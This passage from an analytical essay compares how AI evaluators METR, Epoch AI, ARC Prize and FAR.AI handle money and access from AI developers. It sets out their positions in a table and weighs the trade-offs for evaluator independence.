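A fund can't guarantee access either. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it had fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators who need to hear from a developer's staff will learn less if those staff are afraid to talk.

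### Where the reasons conflict

The table compares the positions. Dashes mean that a question is unclear or doesn't apply.

| | METR | Epoch AI since June 2025 | ARC Prize | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from developers | Refuses it | Accepts it for specific work | Accepts donations | Accepts fees up to 10% of revenue |
| In-kind support | Accepts usage and access | Accepts usage and early access | Accepts unrestricted credits | — |
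| Who owns or controls the items | — | Epoch, for new benchmarks | ARC Prize | — |
| Who sees the items | — | Everyone, or any company on equal terms | Everyone sees public tasks, but no sponsor gets special access to the others | — |
| Stated reason | Accuracy and freedom to choose research | Profits support public research | Money improves the games and doesn't affect scores | Charging avoids a subsidy, and the limit protects independence |

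METR considers working for developers without pay a condition of independence, while FAR.AI's reasoning, which Epoch shares, implies that such work is a gift from the evaluator's donors to a very rich company. Both views have merit. When METR tests a model before its release, the public gets a report, but the developer also gets expert advice it would otherwise have to buy. A common fund would meet both concerns, provided developers had no say in who received the money.

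ARC Prize and METR disagree about whether rules can make developer money harmless. METR's refusal is simpler to verify, since a single payment would violate it. ARC Prize asks the public to trust a longer list of safeguards while raising money from the companies that benefit most from its work. Its approach seems reasonable for a benchmark with private questions and a fixed scoring method, though it would be more convincing if the donation page didn't offer influence. METR's caution makes more sense for a confidential review that depends heavily on the evaluator's judgement.

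Some of the differences in evaluators' funding choices come from the kind of work they do rather than from principle. METR spends heavily on staff and model usage, and developers can provide the usage for free. An expert-written benchmark needs cash to pay its writers. METR has also bought test items, offering bounties for difficult agent tasks in December 2023, so donations can cover writers as well as staff. But METR's example can't show how many donors would pay for a test of research mathematics.
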